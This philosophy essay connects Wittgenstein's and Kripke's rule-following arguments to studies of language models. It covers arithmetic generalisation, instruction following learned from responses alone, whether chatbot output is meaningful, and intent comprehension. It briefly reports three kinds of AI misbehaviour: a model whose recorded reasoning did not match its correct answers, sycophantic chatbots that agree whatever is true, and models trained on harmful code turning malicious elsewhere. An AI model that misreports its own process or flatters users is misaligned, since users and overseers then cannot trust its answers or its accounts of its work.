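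Wittgenstein doesn't equate the meaning of words with their effect. He denies that "Milk me sugar" is an order to stare, even if it makes a hearer stare and the speaker said it for that purpose.

An intentionalist will say that the builder means by "Slab!" that the assistant should bring him a slab. Wittgenstein agrees that the builder wants this, but denies that wanting it consists in thinking a longer sentence, such as "Bring me a slab", while saying the short one. In English the two sentences have the same sense because people use them for the same purpose, and the builder's tribe has no longer sentence for him to think. This is a good argument against silent sentences, but Grice didn't believe in them either. The scene is stronger evidence against the claim about process, because the assistant can respond correctly to every call without representing anything about the builder's mind.

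The assistant's response to the call shows whether he understands it, though one delivery proves little, since someone who knew no words might happen to pick up a slab. Wittgenstein says that to understand a sentence is to understand a language, which is to be "master of a technique". A person can have the technique and still do the wrong thing. Wittgenstein describes an absent-minded man who turns left at the order "Right turn!", clutches his forehead, says "Oh! right turn" and turns right. The correction shows that the man understood the order all along and hasn't just thought of a new interpretation of it.

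### The pupil who writes 1004

A teacher has taught a pupil to write out number series on orders such as "+2" and has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil says that he went on in the same way and thought he was meant to do this. He takes the order the way most people would take an instruction to start adding 4 on reaching 1000, to start adding 6 on reaching 2000, and to raise the step by 2 again at each further thousand. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking in the direction from fingertip to wrist.

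The difficulty is easier to see with the two rules written out. If *n* is the last number written, the teacher's rule gives the next number as *f*(*n*), and the pupil's gives it as *g*(*n*):

- *f*(*n*) = *n* + 2 for every *n*
- *g*(*n*) = *n* + 2 if *n* is below 1000, *n* + 4 if *n* is at least 1000 but below 2000, *n* + 6 if *n* is at least 2000 but below 3000, and so on

Every example from the lessons fits both 1002 and 1004 as the number after 1000. The teacher needs something that makes 1002 right and 1004 wrong, and might appeal to the formula "*n* + 2". Wittgenstein accepts that a formula can determine every step, in the sense that people with the usual training all take the same steps when they use it. We can also say that a formula like *y* = *x*² determines *y*, in the sense that it is the kind that gives one value of *y* for each *x*. But the pupil can write down "*n* + 2" himself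 and apply it in his own way, so the formula doesn't settle which way is right.

The teacher might then explain that the pupil should add the same amount every time. But the pupil can agree and still insist that adding 4 after 1000 is doing the same. Such an explanation replaces one expression with another, which the pupil must again apply. Wittgenstein makes the point with a signpost, which a walker could follow either in the direction the finger points or in the opposite direction. A second sign could explain the first, but then the walker would have to know how to take the second. He concludes that "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". If any action can agree with a rule under some interpretation, it can also conflict with the rule under another, and then neither agreement nor conflict means anything.

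The teacher may finally say that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein doesn't deny it. But the teacher may not have thought about that step, and he certainly didn't think about writing 100,036 after 100,034. If he says that he already knew the answer, this amounts to saying that he would have replied "1002" if asked. He may say instead that he meant the pupil to write the next number but one after every number. But he and the pupil disagree about what that general instruction requires at 1000.

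Wittgenstein thinks the teacher imagines that his act of meaning ran through the whole series in advance. He compares this to how we think about machines. We work out from a drawing how a machine's parts will move, and the movements seem to be in the machine already. But a real machine's parts can bend, break or melt, and the drawing represents a definite movement only because we know how to use such drawings. On his view, the teacher did mean 1002, but this is true because of how people teach and use orders like "+2", not because a mental act contained the steps.

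### The gap between an order and its execution

Suppose someone wants another person to raise his arm, and shows him by raising his own. The other person still has to know that he should copy the movement and not just watch it. Pointing at him and making encouraging gestures would only add more signs. Wittgenstein voices the thought that there is a gulf between an order and its execution, which "has to be filled by the act of understanding", because the order itself is only sounds or ink marks. An intentionalist will add that the hearer understands by finding out what the speaker means.

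Wittgenstein imagines someone asking how we can know what a speaker means when we see only the speaker's signs. He replies by asking how the speaker can know, when he "has nothing but the signs either". On its own, this reply isn't convincing, because speakers don't normally learn what they mean by listening to themselves, and a user who types "Delete all the test files" may be picturing a particular folder, which the agent can't see. But it fits the rest of Wittgenstein's argument. The speaker could apply a picture or an inner sentence in various ways too, so having one in mind doesn't fix what the order requires.

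A complete record of what passed through the teacher's mind might contain the words "add 2" and an image of the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. The pupil could study this record and still write 1004 after 1000. If the teacher's intention doesn't itself contain every application of the order, then recovering the intention can't ensure that the pupil continues the series correctly, because he must still apply what he has recovered.

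Recovering intentions can still be useful. The record would help a hearer choose between definite alternatives, such as two folders, if the speaker had one of them in mind. Wittgenstein mentions dancers who try to guess a partner's intention, and he allows that several interpretations of an explanation may occur to a hearer, who could then ask which is right. But he objects to treating all understanding as this kind of guesswork. Someone who has learned to add 2 usually writes 1002 after 1000 without considering any alternative.

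### Kripke's sceptic

Saul Kripke turned these passages into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, summarise it before applying it to AI. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

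- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both addition and quus. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5 to 68 + 57. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition by "plus". He doesn't dispute that 68 + 57 = 125 in arithmetic. His question differs from Hume's doubt about whether the future will resemble the past. Even someone who could predict all her future answers would not have said what makes them right or wrong by the meaning she gave the word.

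It would not help her to reply that she was always disposed to answer 125, whether or not anyone asked, because dispositions include bad habits. A child who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give wrong sums, and this doesn't make them right. If she recalls a rule she once gave herself, such as to count out both amounts together, the sceptic will ask what she meant by "count", since she had only applied that word to small collections too.

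Kripke's own answer appeals to the community. The answer 125 is correct because people who check and correct one another's sums would accept it and reject 5, not because of any fact about her taken alone. This explains how someone can sincerely believe that she is following a rule and be wrong. But a community's corrections are also finite in number. If a person's past sums can't rule out quus, it is hard to see how everyone's past sums could rule out a similar function that differs from addition only for numbers nobody has yet added. Kripke describes how people treat each other as meaning addition. He doesn't supply the kind of fact the sceptic asked for, and he didn't claim to.

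### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. He concludes that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp in what they do when they follow the rule or break it. The walker goes the way the signpost points, without interpreting it, because she has learned to do so and because people have a custom of using signposts. This resembles Millikan's claim that hearers pass from words to beliefs without reasoning about the speaker, although Wittgenstein is asking what makes a response correct, not how hearers produce it.

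Philosophers disagree about whether Wittgenstein still thought of using language as following rules. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that he gave this up, and that the regress of interpretations shows why. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, replies that the regress begins only if a rule needs an interpretation before it can determine anything. Child also sees no conflict between rules and use. Chess has its rules because people play it that way, and those rules determine which moves are legal.

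Child has to explain how following a rule differs from behaving in a way that fits it. He imagines someone asking him why he wrote 1002 after 1000. His reason is that the rule "add 2" requires it. If the questioner keeps asking why the rule requires this, he can say that 1002 continues the series in the same way. He then has no further reason for thinking that the rule requires 1002, but he still had a reason for writing it. A parrot that produced the same numbers would have no sense that 1004 was wrong after 1000. A person can also follow a rule without being able to state it. Child once read "Cometh the hour, cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knew at once that something was wrong, but he worked out only later that "cometh" is singular.

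This account stops the regress, but it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because it relies on the idea of treating something as a rule. Child accepts that any explanation of what following a rule is will be somewhat circular, and doesn't think this is a fault. But if he is right that circularity is acceptable, intentionalists can say that the teacher intended the pupil to add 2 each time, and that this intention requires 1002 after 1000 because that is what adding 2 is. The teacher needn't have thought of 1002, and his intention has a content without anyone interpreting it. Similarly, Wittgenstein remarks that an order to do something "orders its own execution" only in the sense that doing that thing is what we call carrying it out.

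I find no good answer to this reply in the number series alone, so here the intentionalist is on firm ground.

If nothing could make an intention require the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, the same would be true of a convention or a history of use, so Lewis's and Millikan's accounts would fail along with Grice's.

Wittgenstein has a better argument about where such intentions get their content. He imagines someone claiming that two people could intend to play chess in a world where nobody else had ever played a game, and he asks how the rules of chess would then be present in their minds. In the actual world, a person who wants to play chess needn't run through the rules, because they exist in rule books, teaching and daily play. If intentions to add 2 or to delete test files depend on shared practices in the same way, then speakers' intentions can't be what first gives words their meaning.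 But this doesn't refute the modest claim that a user's intention fixes what the user meant on one occasion, since the user already belongs to the practice.

### Language models and longer sums

A language model learns from a finite amount of text, which Barman and colleagues compare to the woman's finite history of sums. They gave six models of up to about 7 billion parameters further training on addition, usually with 50,000 examples. They tested the models on numbers of the same lengths as in training and on longer ones, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was correct. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

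| Model and training | Longest numbers in training | Same lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with column positions | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

In the last row, the researchers gave the model extra information about which digits are in the same column. This information didn't include anything about carrying, but it helped the model a great deal with longer numbers.

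In another experiment, they tested whether ten models could find a general rule in a word problem and apply it elsewhere. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write her income as a formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, and then use that formula for a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. On 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B got 91.6 and 90.2 per cent right when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to use their own formulas.

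Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems. Using these formulas, it got 181 answers right with the ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. Much of this drop probably comes from difficulty with long arithmetic. When given the large numbers with their labels and asked to solve the problems directly, the model scored 45.3 per cent, close to the 43.5 per cent it scored using its formulas.

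In the most revealing test, Qwen3-32B was given a step-by-step rule for addition and asked to record every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its record followed the rule in only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero at every step, which should have led to 100,000, and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. A correct answer was therefore poor evidence that the model had used the rule it was given, or at least that it had used the rule as recorded.

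These failures concern generalisation and don't bear directly on Kripke's problem. His sceptic accepts that the woman answers 125 and asks what makes this the right answer. He could ask the same about a model that never made a mistake. Nor does a model's failure on longer sums show that it had learned something like quus, since people also fail at 35-digit sums in their heads. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate difficulty in representing long numbers from difficulty in applying the rule. But they take Kripke's argument as a reason to expect models not to learn rules from finite use. This doesn't follow, because the argument applies equally to people, who also learn addition from finitely many examples.

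The results are also limited evidence about AI systems in general. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and in the tests of formulas and step-by-step addition, the researchers switched off the Qwen models' "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. An agent that can run commands could do the sums with a program, which would remove most of the errors. The sceptic could still ask what makes it an adding program rather than a quus program that nobody has yet tested on large enough numbers.

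A better way to tell a mistake from a different rule is to see what happens after a correction. The absent-minded man corrects himself, while the pupil who writes 1004 can't see what is wrong. Barman and colleagues note that a speaker takes part in a continuing practice of correction, whereas a model in a test is measured only against a fixed set of past judgements. Fenoglio (2026) goes further in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that only the human in an exchange with a language model enforces any standard of correctness. He thinks greater ability wouldn't change this, because having a place in the practice means making commitments and answering for them. Wittgenstein requires less of the builder's assistant, who makes no commitments and corrects nobody. He is still willing to say that the assistant understands "Slab!". An agent that changes what it does when a user objects has at least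 as much of a place in a practice as the assistant does.

### A file the user never considered

Suppose the project contains a file of invented customer orders. The tests read it, but so does a demo that the sales team shows to clients. The user has never thought about whether such a file is a test file, and types "Delete all the test files".

Wittgenstein describes a similar case. Someone asks him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The other person says, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order, and clearly he needn't have. The speaker can truthfully say that he didn't mean gambling, because anyone familiar with such requests knows what they cover, and he would have said no if asked beforehand. Likewise, the user never thought of the colleague's test files, but would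 have said at once that they should stay.

The file of customer orders is different, because the user might not have had an answer ready. The user might have said yes if asked whether to delete the data that the tests use, but no if asked whether to delete the data that the demonstration uses. So there may be no fact about whether the original intention covered this file. Wittgenstein remarks that it would almost be more correct to say that each step in the number series needs a new decision than that it needs an intuition. This is an odd description of writing 1002, but it fits the case of the file well. If the agent asks what to do, the user will have to decide, and may afterwards say "Yes, that's what I meant" without having meant it at the time.

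An intentionalist can accept all this without accepting Kripke's scepticism, on which nothing about the user would settle even the most ordinary test file. An intention can be definite in most cases and vague in others, just as "Stand roughly there" is a good order although nobody has drawn a boundary. But this limits the claim about correctness, because an agent can't match or fail to match an intention that doesn't cover the file. If the agent estimated how likely the user was to have meant that file, it would be looking for an answer that didn't yet exist.

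Appealing to the community doesn't help much with this file either, because programmers disagree about whether the data that tests read is part of the tests. But most would agree that someone unsure about a file other people use should ask before deleting it.

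## Language models that follow instructions after training on answers alone

Instruction tuning pairs instructions with good responses, much as the teacher of Wittgenstein's pupil paired orders such as "+2" with the right series. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that base models learn to follow instructions almost as well from the responses alone. This is surprising, because a pupil who saw only finished series, and never the orders that went with them, could hardly learn to obey the orders.

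### Training with an empty instruction

The researchers used two base models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, and a collection of 1,030 instructions with responses. They tuned one copy of each model in the usual way. For a second copy, they replaced every instruction with an empty string and kept the responses. In each case, training adjusts the model to make a certain quantity as small as possible, where *k* is the number of examples and *p* is the probability that the model assigns:

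| Ordinary instruction tuning | Training on responses alone |
|---|---|
| (1/*k*) Σ −log *p*(response given its instruction) | (1/*k*) Σ −log *p*(response given an empty string) |

The term −log *p* is zero when the model gives the response a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Ordinary tuning lowers this term by making each response more likely after its own instruction. Training on responses alone makes the same responses more likely with no instruction before them, so it provides no information about which response belongs to which instruction.

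The researchers then gave the models new instructions in full. Another language model judged which of two responses was better, with a correction for length. Two equally good models would each win half the comparisons. Against the instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B, the base model won 2.4 per cent of comparisons and the model trained on responses alone won 43.3 per cent. For OLMo, the figures were 4.7 and 43.7 per cent.

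The training text labelled the turns "user" and "assistant", which could have suggested that the response was an answer to someone. But when the researchers used the letters A and B instead, Llama's win rate was still 41.8 per cent. Some responses also began by restating the instruction, which might have revealed it to the model. The researchers used GPT-4 to find and rewrite 99 of these, and OLMo's win rate hardly changed, at 43.3 per cent.

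Hewitt and colleagues concluded that base models already connect instructions with responses, and they tested this directly. They took two instructions at random, each with its own response, and checked whether the model satisfied this condition:

*p*(its own response given the instruction) > *p*(the other response given the instruction)

Instruction tuning did not improve the ranking in either model. Llama succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time before tuning and 77.4 per cent after it, while OLMo succeeded 74.5 per cent of the time before and 74.3 per cent after. Guessing would succeed half the time.

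A base model can assign a higher probability to a good response than to a bad one and still produce neither. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", the most likely continuation may be another request, such as "Give me a recipe for cake". A tiramisu recipe may be less likely, and an essay on carbon offsets less likely still. Training on responses makes both the recipe and the essay more likely relative to another request. Because the recipe was already more likely than the essay, it becomes the most likely continuation.

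The ranking test is easy, however, because a model could reject an essay on carbon offsets just because it isn't about tiramisu. To test whether a base model knows which files "all the test files" covers, one would have to check whether it ranks the right response above a similar wrong one, such as a command that also deletes the colleague's tests.

### Poems, chess games and three rules

If the models only needed to learn what good responses look like, training them on responses that are wrong for most purposes should not help. The researchers tested this by tuning the models on one narrow task at a time, with the instructions left in. They also tried a method without any training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won against the instruction-tuned model.

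| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Responses alone | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Maths word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4 | not tested |

The poetry set had 571 poems, each paired with an instruction to write a poem with its title. Models tuned only on this set still wrote recipes and biographies when asked. But a model tuned on maths problems often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, as answers in the maths set do. Models tuned on chess games, however, responded to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games begin with one of a very few moves.

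In the method without training, the researchers multiplied the base model's probability for each next word by a probability from a simple set of rules, and divided by a number *Z* to make the results add up to 1:

*p*(word) = *p*<sub>base</sub>(word) × *p*<sub>rules</sub>(word) / *Z*

The first rule makes the response more likely to stop as it gets longer. The second changes the scores of 15 words and symbols wherever they could occur. For example, it lowers the scores of "I" and "should", which the base model tended to use when it wrongly refused to answer. The third lowers the score of any word that has already appeared. A score of *r* multiplies a word's probability by e<sup>*r*</sup> relative to a word with no score, so the score of −5 for "I" makes it about 150 times less likely. Leaving out any one of the rules reduced the win rate to between 10 and 17 per cent.

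None of the three rules concerns what the user wants, so they can't have given the model an ability to work out users' intentions. Either it already had that ability or it could respond to instructions without it. But the result shouldn't be exaggerated, because the model with the rules still lost three comparisons out of four, and the researchers printed three sample answers but called only one really good.

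### Stripped and garbled instructions

An earlier experiment suggested that instruction tuning teaches models very little about instructions. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a 770-million-parameter model on several hundred tasks and tested it on others. Each task normally came with a written definition and worked examples. When they reduced the definition to a list of permitted answers, or removed it if the task was to write something, the model did almost as well as with full definitions. With up to 50 training items per task, it also did almost as well when they kept the definitions but gave an example with a wrong answer.

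They suspected that the model had mainly learned what form its answers should take. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, a single training item per task raised the share of answers in the right form from 27 to 97 per cent. The share of correct answers rose from about 13 to 43 per cent, roughly the 42.6 per cent expected from choosing among the permitted answers at random. An agent that had learned only the form would respond to "Delete all the test files" with a well-formed command to delete a randomly chosen folder.

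Their design leaves room for a less pessimistic view. The model still had two worked examples when they removed the definitions, from which a person could often guess the task, and it still had the definition when they gave it a misleading example. Kung and Peng also acknowledged that models might already understand instructions to some degree after pretraining, a possibility they did not study. In a follow-up, they tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had tuned on varied instructions. Removing the definitions at test time lowered its score on writing tasks from 44.4 to 34.8. So the wording of an instruction can matter a good deal when a model is in use, even if it mattered little during tuning.

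These are old results from small models. The answers-only experiment has also become harder to repeat cleanly, because developers now often include instructions and responses in pretraining data. Hewitt and colleagues already saw this happening in 2024 and could not rule it out for Llama-2-7B, although OLMo's developers had not deliberately included such data.

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters on instructions they had garbled, rather than removed, by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model tuned only on garbled instructions scored 78.6 per cent on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 78.1 per cent for one tuned on clean instructions. The first model's score fell to 72.8 per cent when they garbled the test instructions too.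 In one example, the model could pick the sentence with the correct order of adjectives when the instruction was missing its small words, but failed when "correct" was replaced by "following". This is the same pattern as in the smaller models, but the evidence is weaker because a garbled instruction often still shows what the task is.

Researchers still disagree about what tuning adds. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" that models acquire their abilities mainly in pretraining and need only a little tuning. By contrast, *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) treats instruction following as an ability that models acquire after pretraining, and proposes a way to separate it from the knowledge they already had. The disagreement is partly about words, because a base model that ranks the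 right response above others but doesn't give it has part of the ability, and tuning supplies the rest.

### Learned pairings or a model of the writer

One possibility is that the base model has already learned from its training text which responses conventionally go with which forms of words. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, used crude pairings of this kind. It looked for words such as "mother" and gave a set reply such as "Tell me more about your family", as Bonard explains in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024). A language model's pairings would be far more flexible and could depend on the whole conversation, but they still would not involve representing anyone's intentions.

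Alternatively, the model may have learned to infer writers' intentions during pretraining. Jacob Andreas proposed in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that models predicting text sometimes infer partial and approximate representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. Bonard suggests that inferring what a writer intends to communicate could be the easiest way to predict what comes next, though he doesn't claim that models do this. If they do, tuning only exposes an ability that the model already had.

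*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, presents a related view, comparing a language model to an actor or author who can simulate many characters. In this view, the model learns the characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

The results for poems fit this view and the learned-pairings explanation equally well. Training on poems could select a character who does as people ask, since someone who writes a poem when asked would probably also write a recipe when asked. Alternatively, the training could make the model more likely to reply than to continue the request, and it would draw the reply from pairings it had already learned. The chess results don't help decide between these explanations. The inputs in the chess set were only the players' ratings, not requests, so listing moves after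 them doesn't suggest a character who obeys requests.

Training on harmful code provides better evidence for characters. According to *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), a summary of the company's work, models trained to produce harmful code without any context also behave maliciously in other ways. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for harmful code. The code is harmful in both cases, but only someone who supplies it unasked seems malicious. A defender of pairings could reply that the model learns to link harmful code to explicit requests for it, which stops the malicious behavior from spreading.

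Even if the model simulates a character, that concerns the assistant's intentions, while intention recovery concerns the user's. The two are connected, because what a helpful assistant would do depends on what the user meant. But a model could learn to sound helpful without representing what the user meant, and the assistant it simulates would then often be mistaken.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which the words stay almost the same but the user's state of mind differs. Suppose that, according to a project note, some of the test files are now in a shared folder. In one session the user wrote the note that morning, and in another a colleague wrote it and the user hasn't seen it. The user then types "Delete all the test files". An agent that keeps track of what the user knows should be more likely to include the shared folder in the first session than in the second,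 while an agent that relies on the words in front of it would tend to treat the sessions alike. One success would be weak evidence because the training text may contain similar situations. Researchers would therefore have to vary the case in unfamiliar ways. They could also look inside the model for a representation of the user's intention.

A more expensive experiment would be to pretrain a model on diaries, letters and stories that reveal much about people's aims but contain no requests followed by responses, and then tune it on responses alone. If the model followed instructions, request-response pairings learned in pretraining would be a poor explanation. If it didn't, Andreas could still be right that the model represents writers' intentions, but that ability would not be enough to make it follow instructions.

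### How people understand a chatbot

People easily understand a chatbot's replies, even though perhaps nobody meant the words. This seems to count against the view that understanding consists in recovering a speaker's intention. Researchers at the University of Oslo are studying whether Grice's account applies to conversations with language models, and whether people understand human and machine text in the same way.

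Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

They defend the third claim by describing how developers train chatbots. The training rewards text that scores well on a model of human raters' preferences, and nothing guarantees that such text will consistently express any particular thought. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it's P. A flattering chatbot might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right but "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because its training rewards the word "Yes" whatever the word expresses. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third claim and hold that ChatGPT has beliefs,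 desires and intentions. Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the first. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They think only a speaker's intention can settle which it means, and that the reply has no meaning because the chatbot has no such intention. Readers take it to be about the animal because they pretend a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning", and say people would do the same if an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence.

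If they are right about readers, people understand chatbots the way Grice described, by attributing an intention to the speaker, but here the intention is imaginary. Weizenbaum's secretary seems to be an example. She had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a short exchange with the program she asked him to leave the room. People can evidently treat a program as a speaker even when they have reason to know it isn't one. But this doesn't show that she had to imagine a speaker to understand "Tell me more about your family". She may have understood the sentence first, and only then felt that someone was talking to her.

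Millikan would say that a reader of "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can form a belief about Madrid directly, whatever produced the words. Both accounts therefore predict that people will understand chatbots, so the fact that they do doesn't favor either account. A more useful test would compare readers who think a person wrote a text with readers who are convinced that nobody did. If the second group understood plain statements equally well but missed more hints, this would suggest that readers imagine a speaker when interpreting hints but not when interpreting plain statements.

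Stone and Stojnić are concerned with the meaning of words themselves, and their argument is compatible with Grice's analysis of speaker meaning. If a chatbot has no communicative intentions, Grice's analysis implies that it doesn't mean anything by its words. Stone and Stojnić leave open whether it means anything by them. They imagine a doctor who points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He has Mary in mind, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. Stone and Stojnić conclude that words can have a public meaning that the speaker didn't intend.

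The example only partly supports them, because the doctor did intend to communicate something, and only the details went wrong. It doesn't show that words would have a meaning with no intention behind them. To show that they would, Stone and Stojnić argue that even for people, intentions don't determine which word someone has used. A speaker who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake, and has then used the word "bat". Which word someone has used depends on the process that selected it and on its history in the language. This goes further than Stone's earlier work with Lepore, in which the speaker's intention selected among words that sound alike.

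Whether a language model has a suitable process is partly a technical question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has a single vector, or list of numbers, for a name such as "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. But as Stone and Stojnić explain, current models use the surrounding text to compute a new vector each time a word occurs. A model can therefore treat "racket" differently in a sentence about tennis and one about noise. This answers the objection, though it doesn't show that the vectors refer to anything.

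Chatbots are the hardest case for the claim that understanding correctly means matching the speaker's intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that someone who took a chatbot's reply about flying mammals to be about cricket bats would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it, but only chosen a less useful interpretation. Most people would call this a misunderstanding, and they seem to be right. A Gricean can restrict the claim to speakers who have intentions, but then needs another standard for chatbots, and that standard might also apply to people.

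### From outputs to inputs

The argument over whether there are intentions behind a language model's words doesn't settle how the model understands what people write to it. When a user types "Delete all the test files", the user clearly has intentions, and the question is whether the model represents them. An agent could delete the right files without writing a reply. Philosophers would then have no output whose meaning they could dispute, but they could still ask whether the agent had worked out what the user meant.

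On Stone and Stojnić's view, an agent's reply, "I have deleted all the test files," can be meaningful, and true or false, even if the agent represents nothing about the user's mind. Their defence of meaningful outputs therefore does not support the idea that models recover users' intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that because models learn only from text, they have no information about the things that words refer to, and so can't interpret other people's communicative intentions. If this is true, no language model recovers what its user means. But this premise doesn't follow from the conclusion that outputs are meaningless. Because it concerns what information a model contains, evidence from inside models could count against it. And an agent that lists the contents of a folder gets information from the files themselves, even though it receives it as text.

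## Three tests of whether a language model tracks what the user meant

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that language models can't interpret people's communicative intentions can be tested experimentally. Three studies from 2026 look for evidence in different places: in how a model's answers vary with the wording of a question, in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and in whether it guesses or asks. The studies are relevant to the claims about process and correctness. They don't test whether intentions determine what an utterance means, because in each study the researchers decide beforehand what the imagined user intends.

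### Changing the wording and changing the question

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, start from the idea that someone who understands a question will answer it the same way however it is worded, and will answer a different question differently. Because one good answer proves little, they ask many versions of many questions and divide the variance of the answers into three shares. If *v* is the answer, *I* the intent and *p* the wording, the shares are:

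- *Intent sensitivity*, the share due to differences in what the user is asking: Var(E[*v* | *I*]) / Var(*v*)
- *Articulation sensitivity*, the share due to different wordings of the same question: E[Var(E[*v* | *I*, *p*] | *I*)] / Var(*v*)
- *Model uncertainty*, the variance that remains when the model answers exactly the same prompt repeatedly: E[Var(*v* | *I*, *p*)] / Var(*v*)

For example, suppose half of a model's users want to know how long pasta takes to boil and half want to know how long potatoes take. Each question comes in two equally common wordings. The model's average answers are 9 and 11 minutes for the two pasta wordings, and 19 and 21 minutes for the potato wordings. Its answers to any single wording have a variance of 4.

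The averages for the two intents are 10 and 20. Each is 5 minutes from the overall average of 15, which gives a variance of 25. Each wording's average is 1 minute from the average for its intent, which gives a variance of 1. Residual uncertainty adds 4, for a total of 30. Intent therefore accounts for 83 per cent of the variance (25/30), wording for 3 per cent (1/30), and residual uncertainty for 13 per cent (4/30).

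For the experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 24 estimation questions in each of five areas, such as transport and personal finance. Each question has a gap that can be filled by 12 different words or phrases, called "intents". One question is how many grams of fibre are in a serving of some food, and its intents include black beans and oatmeal. The researchers made ten wordings of each question by translating it through other languages and back into English. Two people checked 200 of the rewordings. One judged that 95 per cent kept the original intent, and the other judged that 91 per cent did. Five open models then answered every version 25 times.

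Intent accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the two smallest models, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50 per cent in the other three. Averaged across all five models, intent accounted for 38.5 per cent, wording for 15.7 and residual uncertainty for 45.8. Size helped only up to a point, since a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. Asked how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events, one model gave answers that clustered around 40 for some wordings and often exceeded 100 for others.

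These shares depend partly on the choice of questions. If the second group of users in the example asked about a dish that takes 40 minutes, and nothing else changed, the intent share would rise from 83 to 98 per cent, even though the model would understand users no better. Comparing models on the same questions is therefore more informative than the shares themselves.

A high intent share also doesn't show that a model recovers intentions. Imagine a program that works out the conventional meaning of an English sentence and looks up the answer in a table. It answers "10 minutes" to every wording of the pasta question and "20 minutes" to every wording of the potato question. Intent then accounts for all the variance, so the program gets a perfect score, although it represents nothing about who is asking or why. It would get the same score if the two answers were swapped. Kunievsky and Evans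 accept that their test measures consistency, not accuracy, and want people to use it alongside tests of accuracy.

The program does so well because of how the researchers define intent. Under their definition, two prompts have the same intent if they reliably produce the same distribution of answers. A question about a coin toss and a question about whether a random number is positive therefore share an intent if the answer to each is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Grice would say that the people asking these questions mean different things. In a second experiment, on bank loans, the "intents" are 12 invented applicants. A bank employee who submits their details wants the same thing each time, a decision about the applicant, and only the applicant's details change.

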